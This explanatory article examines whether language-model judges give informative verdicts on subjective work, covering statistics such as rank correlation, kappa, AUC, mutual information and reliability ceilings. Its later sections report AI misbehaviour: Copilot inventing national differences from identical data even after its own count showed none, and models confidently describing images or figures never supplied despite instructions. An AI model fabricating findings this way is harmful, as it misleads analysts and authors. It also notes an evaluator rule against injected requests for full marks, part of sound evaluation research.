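# Do language models give informative judgements of subjective work?

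## How language models are used to judge work that has no answer key

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that continues a text by producing words likely to come next. These programs have become good enough at this that people now use them to mark essays, score business plans and criticise manuscripts. Researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the grading of machine-written text such as summaries, where a model was a cheaper substitute for human raters. It has since spread to work that people write.

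Much of that work is subjective, meaning that it has no answer key and competent judges partly disagree about its quality. Examples include pitches, essays, stories, research proposals and academic papers. Here, an evaluator is a language model together with the prompt and settings chosen for judging such work. The same model with a different prompt is a different evaluator and may well give different scores.

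### One pitch, from prompt to score

In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) had 400 people write a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera, then had a language model score the technical quality of each pitch. The paper includes the complete evaluator prompt, which gives the model the role of an expert evaluator and lists four facts about the camera: its colours, a two-hour battery, 5× optical zoom and video at 30 frames per second. The prompt's rubric describes what earns each of four scores on two dimensions, information quality and communication quality. The model must look at the whole pitch before scoring, compare it with all four levels, apply their wording literally "rather than grading relative to other pitches", and give no half points. It must also treat everything inside the pitch as material to judge, not as instructions, in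 case a writer inserts a request for full marks.

Suppose a pitch for a camera covers the zoom, the video and the colours in clean prose but leaves out the two-hour battery life. Level 3 for information quality allows minor omissions, while level 2 is for pitches that omit important details. The evaluator might give a 3 for information and a 4 for communication, with a short explanation of each. Another careful marker could give a 2 for information, because battery life matters to someone buying a camera. So the task leaves room for judgement, even though Jo and Raghavan narrowed it by telling the model to disregard originality, persuasiveness and marketing appeal. Under those instructions, a dull but complete pitch can earn 8 out of 8, and the score is not a forecast of investors' interest.

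The model receives all of this as one run of text. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-evaluator in Strategy Research*, write the input as

s = rubric + context + prompt + item + permitted answers,

joined end to end. The model breaks *s* into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next, including "1", "2", "3" and "4". If the settings always select the likeliest permitted answer, the score is whichever digit has the highest probability given *s*. At a higher "temperature", a setting that makes the choice more random, the software draws from the probabilities, and a second run can return a 4 where the first returned a 3. Everything in *s* can move those probabilities, the phrasing and layout of the prompt as well as the content of the pitch. That is a problem of reliability, the consistency of scores across repeats,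 prompts or judges.

Evaluators in practical use add other steps around this core. *DealsFlow* (Tang and Carson, 2026) describes one used by Sapphire Capital Partners, an early-stage fund manager in Belfast. Software extracts the text of a start-up's slides and gathers company-register data and the results of up to ten web searches. The model then rates six categories from 0 to 100, citing evidence. A rating of 75 or more means exceptional or clearly strong, 55 to 74 means credible with open questions, 35 to 54 means weak, and anything lower means poor or incoherent. Ordinary code then calculates a weighted average, with weights of 2.0 for founders, 1.0 for vision, and 1.5 each for market, finances, traction (signs of real demand) and differentiation. A company rated 75 for founders, 80 for vision, and 70, 60, 50 and 65 for the other four scores 597.5 / 9, or about 66.

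Two safeguards can lower that figure, and none can raise it. The code caps an early-stage company's score in a factual category at 78 if nothing outside the slides supports it, and a second call to the model looks for contradictions and can take off up to 20 points per category. The system can automatically reject an application that scores below a threshold, but only a person can approve an investment. The fund's rubric doesn't describe each score band for each category. For example, it doesn't specify what separates a 60 from a 70 on market potential, so the model has far more latitude there than with the camera.

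Rubric writers can narrow that latitude by asking about things a reader can find on the page. *Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) describes an undergraduate research programme whose organisers replaced phrases such as "contagious enthusiasm" with criteria such as whether the applicant mentions both an interest in science and a wish to continue in it. The coordinator could then check each score against the cited passage. But an applicant can mention an interest without having much of one, so a score that is easier to check may be a worse measure of the quality the organisers care about.

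### Scores, comparisons and comments

The camera evaluator works pointwise, scoring one piece at a time on a scale. In pairwise judging, the evaluator compares two pieces and picks the better one. This avoids the question of what a 6 means, but the number of comparisons grows quickly (100 pitches make 4,950 pairs), and the order in which the two pieces appear can affect the choice.

Pairwise verdicts are also relative, so the winner may be the better of two bad pitches. A founder deciding whether to quit a job and a teacher deciding who passes both need an absolute verdict. Pointwise scores look absolute, but they are only as absolute as the rubric behind them. A marker who grades on a curve gives relative scores on what looks like a fixed scale. Researchers mix these formats more freely than they should. Chehbouni and colleagues examined how several teams tested evaluators against SummEval,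 a standard collection of human-rated summaries. The human raters had compared five summaries at once, on a scale from 1 to 5. The teams had their models score summaries singly or in pairs, on scales that included 1 to 3 and 1 to 100, then checked the results against the human ratings.

An evaluator can return an explanation and suggestions for improvement as well as a verdict. An author also learns more from several scores than from one. Camuffo and colleagues give the example of a business model that gets 4 out of 5 for fit, 3 for novelty, 2 for implementability and 4 for risk, though its author would need the rubric to know whether a high risk score means more risk or less. Written comments can be even more useful, but they are harder to test. A comment such as "you omit the battery life" can be checked against the pitch, but "define your target customer more sharply" suits almost any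 pitch. An explanation also may not describe what produced the score. Camuffo and colleagues treat only the score as data and any note beside it as an aid to auditing.

### Who relies on the verdicts

Founders and writers mostly want to know what to fix, and sometimes whether to continue. In a companion experiment on short stories, Jo and Raghavan gave 100 participants an AI assistant, and 14% of the participants' requests were for opinions or help with the story. People seeking this kind of feedback need comments specific to their draft and protection from sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

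Wormeli (2026), in *Assessment and Grading in a Generative AI, Chatbot Classroom*, describes exhausted teachers who welcome the time that AI grading saves. Universities are also looking to save time, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026). Marking too generously does little harm when marks are used only to rank students, but it does a lot when students have to reach a pass mark. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, urges instructors to be careful about how and when they use these tools.

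Investment funds receive more applications than their analysts can study closely, so a fund mainly needs the ranking to be right near the top. It also needs a record, because it may later have to explain why it turned a company down. Ellis-Taitt (2026), in *The Long View*, worries that when investors use models to screen biotechnology companies before granting a meeting, the models may all judge a company the same way. An error shared by every fund's model could prevent a founder from getting any meetings, whereas an eccentric analyst would block only one. Journal editors sorting submissions face much the same problem, and they also need to know whether an alleged flaw in a paper is real.

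Some researchers use the scores as data, for instance to test whether a training course improves business plans. A uniformly harsh evaluator does little harm to such a study because it lowers the scores of trained and untrained groups alike. An evaluator that rewards length could ruin the study, because a course that only made plans longer would appear to have made them better. Camuffo and colleagues advise against relying on model evaluations at all in some settings, including high-stakes decisions about individuals that need an accountable human and cases where the harm from a wrong verdict outweighs the benefit of saving time.

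### Why the verdicts are hard to check

A tester can check a language model's judgements of arithmetic by redoing the sums, and its judgements of code by running tests, and then count the errors. To check its judgement of a pitch, the tester has to find a criterion, meaning an outside measure to compare the judgement with. In practice, the criterion is either other people's opinions or something that happened later.

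Human ratings and later outcomes are both imperfect checks on a model's judgements. Testers use them to assess validity, the extent to which scores reflect the quality they are said to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human ratings of machine-written text, which found vague instructions and quality terms that researchers defined inconsistently or not at all. Agreement with such ratings may not mean much. Outcomes are slow to arrive, and they depend on luck and competitors as well as on the pitch. In the portfolio that Tang and Carson studied, the fund had not written off any of the 73 investments it had made in the previous two years, which reflects their age more than their quality. Reliability does not guarantee validity, since an evaluator that always rewards length can be perfectly reliable without measuring quality.

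Expert disagreement makes checking harder, but it doesn't make quality arbitrary. If it did, one expert's scores would be no help in guessing another's. Part of the disagreement has nothing to do with the work at all. It comes from severity, a judge's tendency to score low or high overall. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) separates severity from quality with a standard tool of educational testing, the many-facet Rasch model. For each step on the rating scale,

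log-odds of the higher score = quality of the piece − severity of the rater − difficulty of the dimension − difficulty of the step.

Each extra unit of rater severity divides the odds of the higher score by about 2.7. Two raters who differ by one unit will often give the same piece different scores, even though the model assigns it a single quality value.

Experts also disagree because they value different things. One investor cares most about the founders and another about the market, and between two pitches of nearly equal merit there may be no fact about which is better. Averaging several raters' scores reduces the effect of individual quirks. Katcharovski and Maxwell (2025), in *Predicting Business Angel Early-Stage Decision Making Using AI*, trained three students to grade 31 television pitches on eight factors and used the mean as their human standard. Averaging would not remove a prejudice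 that all three shared. Any noise that remains in the experts' scores also limits how closely any evaluator can match them.

### Four statistics on six invented pitches

The scores below are invented, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Pitch | Expert panel | Judge X | Judge Y | Trading after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 10 | yes |
| B | 6 | 5 | 8 | yes |
| C | 5 | 6 | 9 | no |
| D | 4 | 4 | 7 | yes |
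| E | 3 | 2 | 5 | no |
| F | 1 | 3 | 6 | no |

Rank correlation, usually Spearman's ρ, measures how closely two judges agree on the order of the pieces. It runs from −1 (reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical). With no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where *n* is the number of pieces and *d* is the difference between a piece's two ranks. Judge X ranks the six pitches in the same order as the experts, except that it swaps B with C and E with F. Four pitches are therefore off by one place each, so Σd² is 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/210 = 0.89.

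The share of pairs ordered correctly is easier to picture. Six pitches make 15 pairs, and Judge X orders 13 of them (87%) the same way as the experts, compared with about half for random guessing.

Quadratic weighted kappa, a common measure in essay scoring, depends on the scores themselves and not just their order. It equals 1 minus the ratio of two averages. The first is the average squared gap between the judge's score and the experts' score for the same pitch. The second is the average squared gap when every score from the judge is paired with every score from the experts, which is the gap expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when the scores are identical and 0 when they agree no better than chance. Because the gaps are squared, a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. For Judge X, the two averages are 1.33 and 7.83, so kappa is 1 − 1.33/7.83, or 0.83.

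AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits a criterion with two values. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half, so random guessing averages 0.5. Three of the companies are still trading and three are not, which makes nine pairs of a survivor and a failure. Judge X scores the survivor higher in seven pairs, an AUC of 0.78, and the experts do so in eight, an AUC of 0.89. A difference of one pair is too small to be meaningful in a sample this size. Tang and Carson calculate that even 142 investments, 43 of them write-offs, leave a margin of error of about 0.10 either side of an AUC.

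Judge Y gives every pitch exactly three points more than Judge X. This doesn't change the order of the pitches, the rank correlation, the share of correct pairs or the AUC, but kappa falls from 0.83 to 0.39. A fund that meets the two highest-scoring founders will meet the same two whichever judge it uses. If it meets everyone who scores 7 or more, it will meet one founder using Judge X and four using Judge Y. Subtracting three from Judge Y's scores removes the gap, but the size of that correction is known only because the experts also scored the pitches. Real evaluators differ in this way too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found models whose scores correlated about equally well with human marks but differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point essay scale.

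### Three questions for the evidence

A judge's output may not depend on the work it is given. A judge who gave all six pitches an 8 would have a kappa of 0, an AUC of 0.5 and an undefined rank correlation. A founder who saw only one reply would not notice, since an 8 with a few encouraging remarks looks like a judgement. We can test for this by changing or removing the work and checking whether the reply changes.

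Scores that vary from pitch to pitch may reflect length, polish or confident wording rather than quality. To test this, researchers need either edits whose effect on quality is known or a comparison with expert judgements and outcomes.

One test of an evaluator is whether it adds to what the user already knew. Tang and Carson fitted a simple statistical model to three facts about each company: its sector, its stage and the size of the fund's first cheque. The model did not use the pitches, yet its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.27 with later investment returns. A fund already has those facts, so an evaluator that reached 0.27 by picking up the same ones would give the fund no new information.

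## When a judgement carries information about quality

A verdict is informative if it should change what a reader believes about the quality of the work. Mutual information, a measure from information theory, gives the average size of that change. It depends on the evaluator's whole pattern of verdicts, so a single verdict is not enough to calculate it.

### What "promising" is worth

Suppose that half of 100 business plans are good and half are weak, and that an evaluator sorts them like this:

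| | Called "promising" | Criticised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good plans | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Weak plans | 42 | 8 | 50 |

Before seeing the judgement, a founder who submits one of these plans should think it 50% likely to be good. Praise raises that to 53%, because 48 of the 90 praised plans are good. Criticism lowers it to 20%, because only 2 of the 10 criticised plans are good. Criticism is therefore worth taking seriously, but 90% of founders get praise and learn almost nothing from it.

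For a verdict J and a quality Q, mutual information is

I(J; Q) = Σ p(j, q) log₂ [ p(j, q) / (p(j) p(q)) ],

where the sum runs over the four cells of the table. Each logarithm compares the actual share of plans in a cell with the share that would be there if verdict and quality were unrelated. Good, praised plans make up 0.48 of the total, against 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45 if there were no relation. The four terms are 0.045, −0.042, −0.026 and 0.054, which add up to about 0.03 bits. A full bit would settle whether each plan was good or weak, so this evaluator removes about 3% of the uncertainty. Roughly nine tenths of that comes from the ten criticisms.

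The percentage of correct verdicts would not show this. The evaluator is right about 56 plans (48 good and 8 weak). Another evaluator that praised 28 good plans and 22 weak ones would also be right about 56, but each of its verdicts would carry only 0.01 bits, because it would move the probability that a plan is good only to 56% or 44%. Youden's J, a measure from medical testing, is the share of good cases that get a positive verdict minus the share of bad cases that do. It is also the same for both evaluators, at 0.12.

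How much a verdict changes the probability that a plan is good also depends on what that probability was beforehand. This evaluator's praise multiplies the odds that a plan is good by 0.96/0.84, or 1.14, and its criticism divides them by 4. If only one plan in ten were good, praise would raise the probability from 10% to 11%, and criticism would lower it to 3%.

Mutual information doesn't distinguish correct verdicts from consistently reversed ones. An evaluator that called every good plan weak and every weak plan good would score a full bit, because anyone who knew this could reverse its verdicts. A founder who didn't know would be badly misled. So people still need an informative evaluator's track record to interpret its verdicts.

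Most research on evaluators reports correlations instead of bits. If scores and quality both follow bell curves, a correlation of r corresponds to −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits of information. That is 0.07 bits at r = 0.3 and 0.32 bits at r = 0.6, so doubling a correlation can more than quadruple the information.

### Why the verdict has to depend on the work

If an evaluator praises weak plans as often as good ones, every cell of the table holds exactly the share expected by chance, so each logarithm is log₂ 1, which is zero. This happens whether the evaluator calls every plan promising or chooses its verdicts at random.

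The data processing inequality is the general form of this result. Suppose that quality can affect the verdict only through the submitted work, W. Then

I(J; Q) ≤ I(J; W) and I(J; Q) ≤ I(W; Q).

If a judgement J depends on quality Q only through the work W, then I(J; Q) can't exceed either I(J; W) or I(W; Q). A judgement that is independent of the work has I(J; W) = 0, so it carries no information about quality, however expert or specific it sounds. Even a perfect reader is limited by how much information the work contains about its quality. If "quality" means whether a company will succeed, a 100-word pitch may contain very little. Processing a judgement afterwards can't add information either. For example, a two-page report written only from a score of 6 contains no more information about the pitch than the score does.

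A judgement must depend on the work to carry information about its quality, but that isn't sufficient, since the verdict of an evaluator that only counted words would depend entirely on the work. The inequality also may not hold if an evaluator has learned of a company's later success from its training data or a web search, which researchers call leakage. Its verdict can then carry information about the outcome that didn't come from the plan. The evaluator would do well in a test on old companies but wouldn't have that information when judging a new one.

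### Information beyond what the reader already knows

Conditional mutual information, written I(J; Q | Z), measures how much information a verdict J adds about quality Q when the reader already has the facts Z, such as the sector, stage and first cheque in Tang and Carson's fund. It is the average mutual information between J and Q within groups of cases that share the same Z, weighted by group size.

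Conditioning on a surface feature can remove all the information a judgement carries about quality. Suppose that 50 of 100 plans are polished and 50 are scruffy, and that 35 of the polished plans and 15 of the scruffy ones are good. An evaluator that praises every polished plan and criticises every scruffy one carries 0.12 bits, nearly four times as much as the evaluator in the table above. But its verdict never varies among polished plans or among scruffy ones, so its conditional mutual information with quality given polish is zero. Anyone who can see whether a plan is polished learns nothing more about its quality from the verdict.

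The conditional figure can also be the higher of the two. If a marker grades first-year and final-year essays each against their own year group, a reader may learn little about an essay's quality from its grade alone, but a good deal if they also know the year. So the same evaluator can be informative to one user and useless to another, depending on what each knows.

### Scoring written reviews without a gold standard

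A written review is harder to handle than a one-word verdict, and often nobody can say for certain how good the reviewed work is. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, get round this by using a second person's review of the same work. Their Generative Estimator for Mutual Information, or GEM, measures how much a candidate review x helps a language model predict the reference review y:

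GEM(x, y) = log Pr(y | x) − log Pr(y).

The model computes each probability one token at a time, with and without the candidate review in its prompt. Suppose a sentence in the reference review criticises a missing comparison, and the model gives it a probability of 1% without the candidate review and 8% with it. The candidate review then provides log₂(8%/1%) = 3 bits of information about that sentence. The average of these scores over many papers estimates the mutual information between the two sets of reviews.

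Two reviews of the same paper share its topic and jargon even if neither contains a useful judgement, so Xu and colleagues first had OpenAI's GPT-4o reduce each review to short lines such as "The reviewer criticizes…", leaving out what the paper was about. A variant, GEM-S, also includes the paper's abstract in the prompt for both probabilities. It estimates mutual information conditional on the abstract, so a reviewer gets no credit for points that anyone could predict from it.

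Xu and colleagues tested GEM on about 180 peer reviews of 30 student project proposals. GEM's scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 with an instructor's grades for the reviews, and GEM-S's scores had a correlation of 0.48. GPT-4o did slightly better, at 0.54, when it graded the reviews directly.

The direct grader, GPT-4o, did much worse on empty reviews. For 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference, the team replaced a human review with one that a model had made up from the abstract alone. GPT-4o's grades rose by 0.72 standard deviations, while GEM scores fell by 0.19 and GEM-S scores by 0.57. Deleting every other sentence of the human reviews lowered GPT-4o's grades by 1.29 standard deviations and both GEM scores by about 0.4. GPT-4o therefore reacted strongly to visible damage but rewarded fluent reviews written without seeing the paper. Adding meaningless filler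 also raised its grades slightly but didn't raise GEM's.

GEM's resistance to filler depended on which model did the rewriting. When Llama 3.2 did it instead of GPT-4o, filler raised GEM scores, and their correlation with the instructor's grades fell from 0.43 to 0.27.

Conditioning also changed how human and machine reviewers compared. Several large models, all now superseded, scored above human reviewers on GEM and on GEM-S with the abstract. When Xu and colleagues also conditioned on the strengths and weaknesses that authors had stated in their own papers, human reviewers scored highest. They suspect that the models had been repeating the limitations authors had already stated, which human reviewers tend not to do.

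A method that works on average can still fail on a single review. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, had models write both faithful and deliberately poor reviews of 100 ICLR papers. An estimator much like GEM gave the faithful reviews higher scores on average. But its AUC for telling a pair of faithful reviews from a pair in which one was poor was 0.48, no better than guessing. Their own method, in which a model decides whether two reviews concern the same paper, reached only 0.54, so neither method gives much help to an author with a single review. Their method reached 0.70 to 0.77 on translations and summaries, where two faithful outputs overlap far more.

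GEM also has a theoretical guarantee, but its conditions are demanding. Suppose reviewer L's reviews are a noisier version of reviewer H's, so that someone could produce them by garbling H's without looking at the papers. If the language model's predictions from H's reviews are within a margin ε of the true probabilities, then with enough papers H's score will be at least L's score minus ε. In the proof, log Pr(y) is the same for both reviewers and cancels. Errors in the model's predictions can lower H's score by at most ε and can't raise L's on average, because no predictions score better on average than the true probabilities. By the data processing inequality, garbling H's reviews can't add information, so with the true probabilities L would score no higher than H. Xu and colleagues call the assumption about the model's predictions strong. The guarantee also doesn't rank two reviewers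 who each notice things the other misses, which is the usual situation.

The bigger problem is that a review can carry information about another review without being good. A reviewer who spots a fatal flaw that everyone else missed gets no credit for it, while two reviewers who share a prejudice get credit for agreeing. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs reference reviews with original human input, because references written by GPT-4o could unfairly put GPT-4o at the top. Robertson and Koyejo similarly concede that a reviewer could exploit their method by adding many details from the paper, whether or not they were useful.

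### Invariance and sensitivity

Editing the work offers another way to test an evaluator, and it doesn't require anyone to know how good the original was. They only need to know whether the edit should matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, describe an evaluator by two probabilities:

- **invariance**, S = Pr(same verdict after an edit that leaves quality unchanged)
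- **sensitivity**, R = Pr(different verdict after an edit that changes quality).

For the camera pitch, rewording the sentence about battery life should not change the information score, but deleting it should. The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it matters. Changing "some" to "all" can invalidate a scientific claim, while a rewritten paragraph may be just as good as the old one. Whether an edit matters also depends on the criterion, since a change of tone is central to style but irrelevant to accuracy. Chen and colleagues therefore let human readers decide which edits matter. Their definition of R counts a change in either direction, so an evaluator that preferred the damaged version would still count as sensitive.

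They prove that neither number limits the other. For any values s and r between 0 and 1, an evaluator can keep its original verdict with probability s after a harmless edit and switch with probability r after an edit that changes quality. No edit belongs to both groups, so the two probabilities can be set independently. This evaluator is contrived, because it has to distinguish the two kinds of edit. The proof shows that an evaluator can be invariant to harmless edits without being sensitive to changes in quality, but whether the two properties are related in practice has to be measured. Chen and colleagues found that real judges were far more invariant than sensitive.

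An evaluator that always returns the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that switches after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Suppose a tester scores evaluators by the weighted average λS + (1 − λ)R, with λ = 0.7 because stability matters most to the client. The constant evaluator scores 0.7 without reading the work. An evaluator with S = 0.8 and R = 0.4, which does respond to quality, scores only 0.68, so any pass mark low enough to admit it also admits the constant evaluator.

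Chen and colleagues' further claim that no single number can separate a valid evaluator from a broken one is too strong. If an evaluator's verdicts are random draws that ignore the work, it is equally likely to give the same verdict twice after either kind of edit, so its S and R add up to exactly 1. The constant evaluator's S and R also add up to 1, so S + R − 1, which is Youden's J applied to edits, is zero for both. This measure can't distinguish an evaluator with S = 0.9 and R = 0.4, which misses most real changes, from one with S = 0.4 and R = 0.9, which reacts to most trivial ones, and a user would want to know which one they had.

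Even a comparison of sensitivity alone can mislead, because sensitivity depends on how large a change in score counts as a new verdict. Chen and colleagues prove this with a constructed pair of evaluators. In one version of their example, evaluator A has invariance S = 0.1 and sensitivity R = 0.9 at its usual cut-off, while evaluator B has S = 0.95 and R = 0.1, so A looks far more sensitive. But if B's cut-off were adjusted to give it the same sensitivity as A, its invariance would be 0.15, slightly better than A's, and B would keep that advantage at every other setting. A fair comparison of sensitivity therefore requires equal invariance.

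### The limit that noisy experts set

Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, calculates how closely even a perfect evaluator can match noisy experts, using classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in examinations. Write an expert score as Y = T + e. Here T is the average score that a whole population of such experts would give the piece, and e is an error that averages zero and is unrelated to T. The reliability of the scores, ρ, is the share of their variance that comes from T:

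ρ = var(T) / var(Y).

Now let J be an evaluator's score. If J has nothing to do with the experts' errors, its covariance with Y is the same as its covariance with T. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

cor(J, Y) = cor(J, T) × sd(T)/sd(Y) = cor(J, T) × √ρ.

This is the attenuation formula. A perfect evaluator has cor(J, T) = 1, so its correlation with the experts can't exceed √ρ. For an additional human expert, their own errors lower the correlation further. If that expert's reliability is ρ₁, their expected correlation with the panel is √(ρ₁ρ).

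Averaging more experts raises the limit. With k experts the reliability of the average is kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁), where ρ₁ is also the correlation between any two of them. Here are the results when two experts correlate at 0.40:

| Experts in the average | Reliability of the average | Highest possible correlation | Expected correlation for one more expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
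| 2 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.61 |

A correlation of 0.50 with the average of two experts would therefore be slightly higher than another expert's, and about two thirds of the maximum possible. With the average of twenty experts, 0.50 would be lower than another expert's. A correlation is hard to interpret without knowing how many experts were averaged and how well they agree.

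The table also shows why a model can agree with experts better than they agree with each other without being superhuman. The model is often compared with the experts' average, while the experts are compared one to one. Uto makes this point about two collections of essays, each marked by two people. In the ASAP collection of student essays, agreement between the two markers averaged 0.75 on quadratic weighted kappa, but a perfect scorer could reach 0.93 against their combined mark. In the ELLIPSE collection of essays by English learners, the figures were 0.50 and 0.82.

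Data from one unusually large panel directly test the formula. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) uses fluency ratings of second-language speech from 80 raters. Pairs of raters correlated at only 0.39, but the average of all 80 had a reliability of 0.98, so a perfect scorer could correlate with that average at no more than 0.99. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.60 between one rater and the panel, and the measured correlation was 0.62.

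At the other extreme, *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.093 for workers' ratings averaged by occupation, which would cap a model's correlation with them at about 0.30. That reliability is uncertain enough that the cap could be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.40. Dividing a model's correlation by such an uncertain cap, to estimate how well it would do against perfectly reliable ratings, could make a mediocre model look excellent.

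The derivation also depends on the experts' errors being independent. If all the experts overrate long essays, that shared preference counts as agreement and inflates the estimated reliability. Uto warns that the true limit may then be lower than the calculated one. An evaluator that also overrates long essays would get credit for doing so, because T is only what experts of this kind think on average.

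### Consistent scores can still be wrong

Random error makes scores inconsistent, which is a failure of reliability, while systematic error pushes them in the same direction each time, which is a failure of validity. Chehbouni and colleagues take this distinction from political science and observe that research on language-model judges has focused on reliability.

Reliability is easier to improve than correlation with quality, because averaging repeated scores reduces random error. Suppose three unrelated factors contribute equally to the variance in an evaluator's scores: the quality of the essay, its length, and chance differences between runs. One run has a reliability of 0.67 and a correlation of 0.58 with quality. The average of ten runs has a reliability of 0.95, but its correlation with quality is only 0.69. No number of runs would raise that correlation above 0.71, because the effect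 of length is the same in every run.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found this pattern in a much larger test, with 21 models and 541,000 judgements. Models that gave highly consistent verdicts on repeated runs often had severe position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. It also found that raw agreement with the reference verdicts overstated agreement beyond chance by 33 to 41 percentage points in every model. An evaluator that can't tell good plans from weak ones can still reach 90% raw agreement by rejecting every plan, if nine in ten are weak.

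High agreement with human raters doesn't make a language model's scores safe to use in research. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) shows that a judge can do well on the standard agreement measures and still produce far too many false positives, meaning differences between groups that don't exist. The risk can even be greatest when agreement is high. For example, a judge could score essays in a particular style slightly higher. This would barely affect agreement across all the essays, but if one of the teaching methods being compared encouraged that style, a large enough study would find a benefit that came entirely from the judge.

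Chehbouni and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for checking validity. Scores should look plausible (face validity), cover everything that matters about the quality in question (content), agree with other measures of it (convergent), and not measure something else instead (discriminant). They should also predict related outcomes (predictive) and fit what researchers already know (hypothesis). Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the scores.

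Early studies of language-model judges relied mainly on convergent validity, measured by correlation with human ratings. Such a correlation doesn't show which part of the human ratings a model has matched. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that models mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance. If an evaluator's marks for originality rise and fall almost exactly with its marks for clarity, the two marks probably reflect a single judgement.

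## Tests that remove, duplicate or swap the input

A tester can check whether an evaluator's output depends on the work without knowing how good the work is. One way is a null test, which uses inputs that don't differ, so any difference the evaluator reports is an artefact. Another is to remove the work and see whether the reply changes.

### The same survey answers from different countries

In *Real signals or artificial stereotypes?*, Kucharski (2026) created 2,000 short survey responses about emotions, labelled them "UK", and added an identical set labelled "US". He shuffled all 4,000 rows and asked Microsoft's Copilot assistant how the two countries differed. Copilot answered that they differed "mainly in tone, intensity, and wording style" and gave a detailed summary of the differences.

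In a second test, Kucharski put the same 200 statements about career aspirations, written by a language model, under each of the labels US, UK, France, Germany and Italy. Copilot again described differences between the countries. When he asked it to dig deeper, it ran a keyword count that gave identical results for every country. Despite this evidence that the responses did not differ, it then offered a more detailed breakdown in which Italians were three times as likely as the British to want a career in the arts, and Americans were 1.5 times as focused on business as the French. An analyst working with a real survey would have had little reason to doubt these figures, because they fit common beliefs about the countries.

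Stereotypes can't be the whole explanation. Frailey (2026), in *Don't Trust LLMs with Open-Ended Text Analysis*, repeated both tests with the country names replaced by numbers. Copilot still described one country's language as "vivid" and "metaphorical" and the other's as more direct. In the careers test, it also gave each numbered country a real flag, including Brazil's and Japan's. The wording of the request may have contributed. "How do US and UK differ in their responses?" implies that they do differ, just as "what are the weaknesses of my plan?" implies that the plan has some.

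Stronger models did better. Frailey gave the same files to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote and ran short Python programs and found that every statement appeared equally often in each country. Its output also suggested that the data might be a test. The Decoder's *Why you shouldn't leave model selection on default in Copilot* describes another repeat of the careers test, in which Copilot's automatic mode and Google's Gemini Flash 3.5 returned national clichés, while ChatGPT Instant and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote code and detected the copies. Copilot and Gemini also detected them once the tester switched to their slower "thinking" modes, though the same kind of switch hadn't helped Frailey with the emotions data. Kucharski mentions a reader's trial in which Claude identified the data as fake but miscounted the statements on one run, and hallucinated on another when the prompt described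 it as a statistics expert.

Running code solved the problem only because the responses were exact copies. In a real survey, almost nobody uses the same words as anyone else, so a count of matching sentences comes out near zero whether or not the two groups think alike. A person or a model has to judge whether "I'd love to run a bakery" and "my dream is a little café" express the same ambition, because code that counts strings can't. A common alternative is to have a model classify the statements one at a time and then count the categories. Kucharski warns that, without the whole dataset in its context, the model may not apply consistent standards.

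Frailey also tested this harder case. Claude wrote 1,000 different responses, and Frailey randomly assigned them to five countries. When asked for an analysis, Claude produced charts and reported "real but moderate" differences. The differences were in the data, but only by chance. Suppose a fifth of all responses begin with "I want". With 200 responses per country, the gap between the highest and lowest countries would average between six and seven percentage points, so a chart could easily show 17% for one and 23% for another. An analysis of dozens of features will find larger gaps. The remedy is to repeat the analysis several times with the country labels shuffled. If the gaps are just as large with shuffled labels, they are noise.

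### When the work is missing

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about images without supplying the images. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that are common in automated testing, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. A request for feedback on a plan similarly implies that the plan was supplied, so a founder whose slides fail to upload might still get a confident critique of them.

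Models can answer questions about images correctly without seeing them. On six standard tests of visual understanding, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy with the images removed. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on one set of questions about chest X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Accuracy fell when they told a model that the image was missing and asked it to guess. A tester who removes the work should therefore do it without telling the model.

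Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two models review 165 machine-learning papers, with and without the figures. Half of the text-only reviews described figures the model had not received, even though its instructions were to write "not assessable" when figures were missing.

The models' scores in Alharbi's study also depended very little on which paper they were reading. He had selected most of the papers for their low, middling or high human scores, which averaged 3.4, 5.4 and 6.8. The models' average text-only scores for the same groups ranged only from 7.0 to 7.2, so an author who got a 7 would have learned almost nothing about which group the paper belonged to. Across individual papers, Alharbi found only weak correlations between the models' scores and the human scores. Both models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, are well behind the best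 now available.

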